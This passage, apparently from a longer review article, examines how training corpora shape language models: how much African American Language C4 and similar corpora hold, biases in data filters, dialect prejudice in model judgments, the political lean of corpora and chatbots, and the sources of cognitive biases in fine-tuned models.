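| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 has the highest share of African American Language. It is only lightly filtered because its developers meant other people to filter it. Its exact share is doubtful, since the reported 0.18 per cent doesn't match the 684,099 flagged documents, which would be 0.39 per cent of the sample. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, has the lowest share, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's.

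Deas and colleagues conclude that every corpus underrepresents AAL relative to the US population. Population is an imperfect baseline, because people who speak AAL often write in mainstream English. But the corpora differ strikingly from one another whatever the baseline.

### Correcting the count

The raters' judgements provide an estimate of the classifier's precision, the share of flagged documents that contain AAL. The last column below gives the number of C4 documents in each band multiplied by the share in which the raters found features of AAL.

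| Classifier's probability | Documents in C4 | Raters found AAL | Implied AAL documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% | 18,743 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% | 4,687 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% | 1,585 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% | 285 |
| 0.9 and over | 120 | 23.0% | 28 |
| Total | 60,204 | 42.1% | 25,328 |

So human judges would accept about 42 per cent of these documents. That estimate is rough because 70 per cent of the documents are in the lowest band, but only about a tenth of the rated texts, roughly 105, came from it. With a sample that small, sampling error alone puts the overall figure between about 35 and 49 per cent.

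Precision normally rises with a classifier's confidence, but here it falls by almost half as confidence rises. Many of the wrongly flagged documents were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A rapper's name may have been reasonable evidence of who was writing on Twitter, but on the web it often appears on a page of keywords. People writing in AAL also use many words that everyone uses, which probably lower the score, while a list of rappers contains few of them. Earlier studies often used a threshold of 0.8, which would leave 1,042 documents in C4, and only about 30 per cent of those would contain AAL.

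The correction covers only about 60,200 of the 280,604 flagged documents behind the published figure of 0.07 per cent. The other 220,400 scored below 0.5, a range the raters' results do not cover. If none of those contained AAL, the flagged documents would include about 25,300 real examples, or 0.007 per cent of C4. If all of them did, the share would be 0.067 per cent.

Nor do the ratings reveal anything about documents the classifier missed, since the raters read only flagged texts. Documents scoring 0.5 or more make up 0.0165 per cent of C4, so

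true share = 0.0165% × 0.42 ÷ recall, or about 0.007% ÷ recall.

If the classifier gave such a score to half of all AAL documents, the true share would be 0.014 per cent. If it gave it to only a tenth, the share would be 0.07 per cent, which happens to match the published figure.

Precision may also differ between corpora, and the raters saw only documents from C4. A strict filter that removes keyword lists will lower the number of flagged documents even if it removes no AAL, so some of the gap between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu may come from the removal of junk text.

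### Lyrics, advertisements and imitation

Text with features of AAL may still be a poor guide to how people speak. About 12 per cent of the flagged C4 documents shared a run of at least eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because the search missed lyrics with altered spellings and songs outside the collection. However, eight tokens is a short run, so some ordinary phrases probably matched by accident. Lyrics are a real part of Black culture, but a model that learned AAL mainly from songs would represent poorly how speakers phrase everyday requests, such as a question about a tax form.

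Raters judged that 51 per cent of the C4 texts in which they found features of AAL were unlikely to be by a native speaker. They attributed most of these to machines. The rest included forum posts that exaggerated the dialect and companies' social media posts, one of which read "Ball out by clicking the link below". Raters can be wrong about this. Raters in an earlier study by some of the same researchers judged 21 per cent of AAL texts written by people to be unnatural or probably not human, though that is far below 51 per cent.

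The raters also considered 28.9 per cent of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, and 24.5 per cent likely to reinforce stereotypes. These two figures are much weaker than the others because the raters hardly agreed. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters each call a quarter of the texts stereotyped at random, they should agree by chance on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5 per cent of texts, which gives a κ of 0. After the team reduced each scale to yes or no, κ was 0.75 for features of AAL and 0.62 for native speakers, but 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes. The last two values come from an average of only about 14 texts per pair of raters.

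The team left both terms loosely defined to capture raters' personal views, so disagreement was to be expected. But most texts went to a single rater, so the share of "stereotyped" texts depends on who read which ones. The question about appropriateness is also limited because a text full of insults may be wrong for a model to write but still help it understand people who write that way.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

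The creators of C4 discarded every page that contained a word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without this step. With the classifier that Deas and colleagues later used, they found that the blocklist had removed 42 per cent of AAL documents and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. Deas and colleagues' counts for the two versions imply a similar loss of AAL documents, 37 per cent.

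One reason is that the list includes a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and a word filter treats it the same way whoever uses it. The filter also does not account for medical or legal contexts. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31 per cent were in largely sexual groups, while others were about health, science, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation, including in discussions of same-sex marriage.

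The classifier's errors affect the removal rates for AAL, since pages of explicit lyrics are likely both to be flagged and to contain a banned word. But the grammatical evidence is consistent with those rates. According to CGEdit, all 17 constructions were less frequent after the blocklist, and sentences without "is" or "are", previously the most common construction, fell sharply. The blocklist therefore changed which features of AAL a model would be trained on, as well as how much AAL there was.

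The blocklist did remove a good deal of offensive material. The raters found lower rates of inappropriate and stereotyped text after filtering. But the blocklist missed text that spelled a banned word with asterisks or as "fuk".

Some other harm filters remove mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, found the names of people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and checked which mentions each filter removed. The blocklist used for C4 removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities in the West, whom the study grouped as "post-colonial", the figures were 3.0 per cent for women and 1.6 per cent for men. Three classifiers that detect toxic language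 each removed less than 1 per cent of mentions in every group, but two of them removed mentions of women at more than twice the rate for men.

Pornography accounts for some of this difference. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. The study covers only people with database entries, who are more often men and more often Western. A filter's effect on mentions of Black celebrities also does not show how it affects text written by Black people.

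### What quality filters remove

Filters that select for good writing can remove more mentions of men than of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one to favour text resembling pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it removed about 44 per cent of mentions of men and 33 per cent of mentions of women. Such filters are also poor at removing harmful text. One trained on Wikipedia kept 85 per cent of all sentences and about 90 per cent of those that harm filters had flagged.

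Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. The classifier had labelled half of these documents AAL and half white mainstream English, each with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text.

This result is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Raters judged that only about 30 per cent of the C4 documents flagged at that threshold contained AAL. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the documents labelled AAL in the test were something else, including keyword lists that a quality filter should remove. The documents labelled AAL were also shorter, averaging 510 words against 785, and many quality filters favour longer documents. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* examined a copy of GPT-3's filter and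 found that doubling the length of a school newspaper's opinion piece raised its score by 9 percentage points.

A second test used AAL from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than tweets or song lyrics. This is encouraging, but the web contains few such transcripts, so where developers look for text may matter more than how they filter it. The test also had no matching conversations in mainstream English, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally when the type of text is the same.

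Subject matter has a large effect on these scores. In the school newspapers, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, while doubling local home values raised a paper's average by only 1 point. The filter gave unreliable news sources about the same scores as reliable ones, and it gave low scores to Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays. Lucy and colleagues also found that a page's topic often predicted its score better than its author's location did. They did not measure race, which people seldom state on their websites, so their study does not show whether filters disadvantage Black authors.

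Language filters can exclude people more directly, by failing to recognize their English. Lucy and colleagues tested one filter on pages that another program had already classified as English, and it was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and others contained foreign names that the filter mistook for another language. Filters change the political leaning of a corpus much less than they change its mix of dialects and subjects.

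### How models judge speakers

The best-known evidence of harm to AAL speakers comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers adapted the matched guise technique, in which linguists play recordings of different dialects and ask listeners what the speakers are like. They put tweets in AAL into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and recorded the probabilities that a model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They then repeated this with versions in standard English. One set of 2,019 tweets had translations with the same meaning, so any difference came from the dialect.

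All 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated AAL most strongly with negative adjectives. GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it about African Americans by name, its top five were all favourable and included "brilliant" and "intelligent". Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text showed that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the results.

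The models also matched AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes hypothetical trials in which the defendant's words were the only evidence. The models favoured conviction for 68.7 per cent of AAL texts and 62.1 per cent of standard ones. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of AAL texts and 22.8 per cent of standard ones. The comparison isolates the effect of dialect, though no real court decides cases this way.

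Post-training seems to have changed what models said about African Americans without changing how they judged AAL. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had also learned from human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the top adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of AAL, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not significant. Larger models predicted AAL text better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, so the prejudice is unlikely to be simply a failure to understand AAL.

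Newer models show the same prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate the tweets in the 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models again gave AAL worse ratings, and the gap widened when they rated both versions together, as an employer comparing applicants might. It also widened when the prompt named the dialect. The researchers present this last result as contrary to the earlier finding that open prejudice was weaker, but the two could both be right, because Hofmann's team had named African Americans and not their dialect. Training Llama to give both versions the same score reduced the bias on some traits when it rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when it rated them together.

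Models also tend not to write in AAL. All six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) were more likely to continue AAL text in standard English than in AAL. When asked to write in the dialect, the models in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) used too little of its grammar and repeated stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, though in a more cheerful tone than the human writers they were compared with.

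### Is the corpus to blame?

None of these studies shows that AAL's small share of a corpus causes prejudice against its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues argue that models learn the prejudice from web text, including parodies of Black speech, and that developers remove open racism but not covert racism. The imitations that Deas and colleagues found in C4 fit this explanation, but neither team trained a model to test it. The share of AAL may also be the wrong thing to measure. A model could learn prejudice from what people write about AAL speakers in mainstream English, and adding caricatures would raise AAL's share of the corpus while making the prejudice worse.

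C4 partly links corpus to behaviour, because T5, one of the models in Hofmann's study, was trained on it. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with the answers of another model built on T5, though on a different subject. They asked the model 294,000 questions about 15 ethnic groups and found that its answers favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arabs. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 per cent near "Arab". They state that this correlation does not prove causation.

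A better test would be to train one model on C4 and another on the version made without the blocklist, then test both on the matched tweets. Both corpora are public. But the blocklist also removed pornography, medical pages and other material, so the researchers would need a third model, trained on C4 with only the AAL documents restored. To choose those documents, they would need a better classifier than the one that labeled lists of rappers as AAL.

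## Left- and right-leaning text in English corpora

Most commercial chatbots give more left-leaning than right-leaning answers to political questions. In June 2026 the Washington Post questioned six of them and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 50 per cent even for Arya, which the social network Gab markets as a conservative model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving arguments from both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

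Researchers have found a similar lean with other methods. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and had seven models judge the sentiment towards the person named. The judgements tended to favour left-wing politicians and disfavour far-right ones. Popular chatbots placed at or left of the centre on a voting advice test from the 2022 Danish election that matches voters with like-minded candidates, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

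Like any output audit, these audits cannot show where the lean comes from. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors found that a small change to the prompt made many popular models more neutral (Harrison, 2025). Companies' choices matter too, as Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan said of the Post's results (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights. This matches the public position of xAI's founder, Elon Musk, and The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention.

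Even a stable political lean can have more than one explanation. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. The others could have stayed stable because their lean came from web text, which changes slowly, or because their companies had not changed their post-training.

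A model's default answers may also reveal little about what it learned. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had 27 models write essays on political statements, first with no assigned role and then in extreme political roles. They plotted the results on the political compass, a chart with an economic and a social axis. Gemini 2.0 Flash was left-leaning and liberal by default, but its essays in the assigned roles covered 67 per cent of the chart, compared with 1 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's corpus presumably contained a wide range of political opinion, so the narrow range of its essays is more likely due to post-training than to the corpus, but the essays alone cannot confirm this.

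### Counting political documents

Outside researchers can trace a model's political lean to its training corpus only if they can read that corpus. The latest version of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the data behind three open models, Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. The team chose these models because their corpora hardly overlap. The results replace figures from other corpora in earlier versions of the paper.

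The team drew the documents by reservoir sampling. The program keeps the first N documents it reads. After that, it keeps document number i with probability N/i, and each time it keeps one, it discards a random one of the N it already holds. This gives every document the same chance of selection without the program having to store the whole corpus. N was 500,000 for Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, and 200,000 for most of the others. The team left out collections of code and mathematics and removed non-English text, so their percentages describe English prose rather than all the training data, and they count a short comment as much as a book.

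Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document got the other model's label. If one model labelled it left and the other right, it got Gemma's label.

| Training data | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
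| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example replies | Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3 preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4 per cent of documents in the first four corpora were politically engaged, compared with 2.5 per cent in the two post-training sets. However, the political content in the post-training sets leans further left. Some of it may come from examples that teach models to be polite, since the keywords of one common topic in the fine-tuning data include "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful".

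Left- and right-leaning documents also differ in subject. Both often discuss the federal government, climate and China. Racial and LGBTQ minorities, renewable energy and affordable housing are more typical of left-leaning documents, while taxes, Christianity, gun laws and the legal side of abortion are more typical of right-leaning ones. A two-to-one ratio of left- to right-leaning documents therefore does not mean that the training data contains arguments in that ratio on each issue.

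### How far to trust the ratios

Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled. They report its F1 score, which for each label is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The average over the three labels was 0.73. Recall was 0.59 for left-leaning articles and 0.75 for right-leaning ones, so the classifier missed a larger share of the left-leaning articles. On a second set of 145 documents from Dolma, recall was 0.81 for left-leaning documents and 0.89 for right-leaning ones. Correcting for recall alone would raise Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to 2.25 using the first set's recall figures, or to 1.94 using the second set's.

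False positives could instead have made the measured ratio too high. The classifier gave a political label to 14 per cent of the neutral news articles. Its error rate on the web must be much lower, because it flagged only 6 per cent of Dolma 3, and most neutral web pages are about subjects like Python code or sport. But if it wrongly labelled even 1 per cent of the neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would account for almost one of the 3.84 percentage points, and the true ratio would be about 1.3. The second test set cannot rule this out, because it contained no neutral documents.

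The classifier's instructions may also have favoured one label. They listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name. Language models can also have their own lean when they judge politics. Hernandes (2024), in *LLMs left, right, and center*, found that GPT-4's ratings of news outlets skewed slightly left of those from Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating service.

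Ceron and colleagues therefore ran a check based on web addresses, which they call classifier-free. Among documents from outlets with a known lean, 80 to 86 per cent came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the check counted only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right, and the list had 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones. If a corpus took the same number of documents from every outlet on the list, 79 per cent would come from left-leaning outlets.

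The surplus of left-leaning text is probably real, since it appears in all six data sets and most of the known errors in recall would hide it. Its size is much less certain than the narrow published margins of error suggest, because they account only for sampling error.

### A score for each policy issue

To compare documents with models, the team also measured support for eight policies. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. The stance score is

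stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing).

In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported expanded environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives (839 − 217) ÷ 1,056 = +0.59. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for the other issues.

| Policy | Supporting | Opposing | Stance score | Left-leaning position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 | Support |
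| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 | Support |
| Expanded social welfare | 658 | 310 | +0.36 | Support |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 | Support |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | Oppose |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | Oppose |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | Oppose |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | Oppose |

"Liberal society" covers civil rights and equality, and "liberal economic policy" means free markets and deregulation. On a test set of 200 documents, the stance classifier's average F1 was 0.81. Two human annotators agreed well about the environment (kappa 0.89) but only moderately about restrictive financial policy (0.48), so the scores are more reliable for some categories than for others.

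To measure the models' own stances, the team used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare for at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated version and one with the opposite meaning, and paired each version with 12 sets of instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. Four of the six versions express the original position and two reverse it, so a model that agreed with every version would score only (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33, on that statement.

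The models' outputs mostly supported the four left-leaning policies and opposed the right-leaning ones, although Pythia's slightly favoured restrictive migration and showed no clear stance on several issues. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88. The correlation was already 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, and it was 0.96 between the fine-tuned version and its fine-tuning data.

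### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Eight issues are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95 per cent interval for Falcon2 and RefinedWeb runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The correlation for Pythia and the Pile was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers. Five of the seven pairs behind the average come from Olmo 3, so those five are not independent evidence.

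A less obvious problem is the wording of the issues. Support is the left-leaning position on four of them and the right-leaning position on the other four, so any corpus or model that leans left will score high on the first four and low on the rest. A hypothetical model that scored exactly +1 on every left-leaning policy and −1 on every right-leaning one would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb scores in the table, even though its scores would not reflect which issues RefinedWeb is most one-sided about. The correlation for Falcon2, which was actually trained on RefinedWeb, is 0.88.

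The high correlations therefore mostly reflect the fact that the corpora and the models both lean left. A simple remedy would be to score every issue so that a positive number always means left. The imaginary model would then have the same score on all eight issues, so it could not correlate with anything. A real model would correlate with its corpus only if it tended to lean further left on the issues where the corpus does. Ceron and colleagues mention one such match, which is that law and order has the weakest stance in both the data and the models. In the RefinedWeb counts, however, migration is weaker still.

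The four pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.96 and a correlation of 0.997 between RefinedWeb and the Pile. Falcon2 was not trained on the Pile, but given the 0.997 figure, its correlation with the Pile must lie between about 0.84 and 0.91. A high correlation between a model and its own corpus therefore cannot show that this corpus was the source.

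*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, an earlier study by Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), ran into the same difficulty with GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. The researchers took 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights and searched five open corpora for documents about each one. Llama 3 70B rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. The researchers then asked eight models about the same decisions, 30 times each. The correlation with Dolma was 0.63 for the Instruct version of the first OLMo and 0.57 for its SFT version, both trained on Dolma. But GPT-4o also matched Dolma and two other open corpora.

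A shared lean to the left explains these results less easily, because it should have made the models match Democratic voters too. Xu and colleagues had survey answers from at least 1,500 Americans on each case, and GPT-4o and both OLMo models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched Democrats, Republicans or the public overall. For Llama 3 70B, the difference was not significant. Its correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its real corpus, and 0.48 with Democrats. Llama 3 70B had also rated the documents, so its own judgments were on both sides of its comparison with the corpus.

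Neither study provides much evidence about post-training. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, but their search found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one data set and 10 in the other. With so few cases, they could easily have missed a real effect.

### Training on partisan text

The best evidence that political text can change a model comes from an experiment in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023). The team continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in missing words, on six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets, and the same three categories from Reddit. They removed text that a classifier flagged as potentially hateful, to avoid creating hateful models.

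The political compass test used 62 statements to score each model on axes from −10 to 10. Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and training on right-leaning text moved them right. Most shifts were small. The largest was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03, or from moderately conservative to moderately liberal, after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64, so the kind of writing mattered as well as its politics.

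The researchers then trained RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. All five received the same examples and settings, so any systematic difference had to come from the partisan text. The versions differed in how well they detected hate speech against particular groups and misinformation from particular partisan sources. Overall performance stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only the overall score would have missed these differences.

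This experiment, like others that further train a finished model on concentrated political text, does not show how much of a large model's lean comes from the 5 per cent of its corpus that is political. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), which combined a corpus audit with a fine-tuning test, has the same limitation. It searched C4 for 15 political topics and found that text about gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights leaned clearly to the left, while text about economic topics was fairly balanced. But the RefinedWeb sample had nearly three documents against free-market policies for every one in favour. The two studies used different topics and different ways of finding documents, so it is hard to say whether the corpora really differ.

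A decisive test would change the balance on one issue and leave the other seven alone. Migration would suit this test because RefinedWeb is nearly balanced on it. From the 234 supporting and 280 opposing documents in the sample, one could keep 234 and 78, 156 of each, or 78 and 234. Each version would have 312 documents on migration, with stance scores of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. The experimenters would do the same across the whole corpus, match the documents for source and length, and train several models from scratch on each version. If the corpus is the cause, the models' stance on migration should shift with the documents, and their stances on the other issues should not change. Giving every model the same post-training would then show how much of the difference remains, which researchers have begun to test for other kinds of bias.

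An auditor could compare each model, without retraining it, with corpora whose stances differ on some issue. Ceron and colleagues found that the Pile and RefinedWeb differ from the Olmo 3 corpora in the strength of their stance on free markets and foreign policy, but two issues are too few to identify a source. More distinctive text, such as state-scripted news, is easier to trace.

### Measuring base models without a survey

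Studies of pretraining would ideally question base models, but these often continue a survey question instead of answering it. Their answers also vary so much with the phrasing that a survey cannot measure their lean, according to earlier work cited by Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*. They measured perplexity instead, which needs no answer. For a text of L tokens to which a model gives the probability P,

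perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P).

Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/16 would have a perplexity of 16, and one that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

Lerner and Yvon compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. For ten of the languages, they ranked five families of parties by how predictable their manifestos were, from 0 for the least predictable to 4 for the most. They measured predictability in bits per character, which is closely related to perplexity, and matched the lengths of the texts. If no family had an advantage, each would have an average rank of 2.

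| Party family | Average rank, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.8 |

Conservative manifestos were more predictable than those of the socialist left. In the European Parliament, text from the main centre-right group was about as predictable as text from the main centre-left group, and text from the Greens was less predictable than both. Predictability therefore does not simply rise from right to left.

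Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, not whether the model agrees with it. A manifesto may be hard to predict because it uses unusual slogans, or easy because the model's training corpus contained similar documents. The same models also tended to produce worse translations for parties whose texts had higher perplexity.

The perplexities of each model's base and tuned versions had a correlation of at least 0.97 across the European Parliament's groups. Lerner and Yvon take this as a sign that pretraining determines how fairly a model treats political groups and that instruction tuning hardly changes it. That is reasonable for predicting and translating speeches, but the result does not show that opinions come from pretraining, because post-training could reverse a model's answers to political questions without making parliamentary speeches much harder to predict.

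### Choosing a baseline

Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document the political composition of their data so that others can judge it. They do not argue that a corpus should contain equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text. They consider complete neutrality impossible, and they point out that giving every opinion the same space could mean including defences of Nazism.

Equal shares of left- and right-leaning text would often misrepresent public opinion. In the survey that Xu and colleagues used, 83 per cent of Americans, including 75 per cent of Republicans, agreed with the Supreme Court's ruling against firing employees for being gay. On lethal injection, 79 per cent, including 71 per cent of Democrats, agreed with the Court's conservative decision. Relative to public opinion, a corpus with documents split evenly for and against each ruling would be too conservative on the first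 question and too liberal on the second.

Public opinion is a poor baseline for questions of fact. As The Decoder notes, some right-leaning positions in the Washington Post's test conflict with the scientific consensus. RefinedWeb's score of +0.59 on "expanded environmental protection" does not separate factual questions from political ones, although a document can accept the evidence on climate change and still oppose a particular tax.

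The meaning of "left" also depends on the country. In Ceron's document classifier, it meant the views of American Democrats, while the statements given to the models came from European elections. Public healthcare counts as left-leaning under both definitions, but many European conservatives support it too.

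## Cognitive biases: pretraining, fine-tuning or chance

Studies of finished models' political lean could not cleanly separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Researchers have come closer with cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people. In the framing effect, for example, people prefer a treatment described as having a 90 per cent survival rate to one described as having a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two are the same. Language models make similar errors. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) studied three of these biases and found them stronger in models that had learned to follow instructions than in their base models, which suggested that fine-tuning was the cause. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this by swapping the fine-tuning data of two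 models.

### Scoring a bias

Each test has a neutral control question and a treatment question, which adds something that would sway a person. In one test of anchoring, the pull of a number someone has just seen, the model plays a quality manager who must decide what share of some testing equipment to give to a new procedure. The control simply asks for the share. The treatment first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. If a₁ is the answer to the control and a₂ the answer to the treatment, then

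score = k × (a₁ − a₂) ÷ max(a₁, a₂),

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model erred as people do. For this test k is −1. A model that answers 40 per cent to the control and 60 per cent to the treatment scores −(40 − 60) ÷ 60, or 0.33. A score of zero means that the anchor had no effect, and a negative score means that it pushed the answer the other way.

Thirty of the biases come from a published test set with 200 management scenarios per bias and five variations of each scenario, for a total of 30,000 tests. The other two, the certainty effect and belief bias, come from the 2024 study, and their scores measure the difference in how often the model picks a particular option. Itzhak and colleagues treat each model's 32 average scores as a vector, and models with similar vectors make similar errors.

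### How much is chance

Fine-tuning a model twice on the same data gives two slightly different models, because a random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times, changing only the seed. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, moved by at most two percentage points, but some bias scores changed sign. OLMo-7B, for example, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. These differences are large, given that they treat scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero.

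The variation across seeds, though reported as moderate, is large relative to the scores themselves. For OLMo on its usual fine-tuning data, the standard deviation across seeds averaged about 0.10 over the 32 biases, and the scores of the developers' fine-tuned version were also about 0.10 from zero on average. An auditor who tests one model on one bias may therefore be measuring little more than the effect of the seed. Averaging the three runs helped somewhat. The averages correlated with the scores of the developers' version at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for the other model, T5-11B.

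### Swapping the fine-tuning data

OLMo's developers fine-tuned it on Tulu 2, a set of conversations with an assistant, while Google fine-tuned T5 on Flan, a set of single questions and answers covering more than 1,000 language tasks. The finished models leaned in opposite directions on some biases. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32.

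Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned both base models on both data sets, a method they call cross-tuning, with three seeds for each of the four combinations. If the biases come from the fine-tuning data, the models tuned on Flan should have similar vectors whichever base they started from. If the biases come from pretraining, the models built on OLMo should have similar vectors whichever data they were tuned on. A mixture of causes, or too much noise, would give no clear grouping.

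The researchers compared the groupings with several measures, including the silhouette score. Let a be a model's average distance from the others in its group, and b its average distance from the models in the other group. The silhouette score is the average of (b − a) ÷ max(a, b) over all the models. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 if models are about as far from their own group as from the other. The table gives the scores for the 32-number vectors and for longer vectors with one number for each of 6,000 scenarios. The last column is a check on models that other people had fine-tuned.

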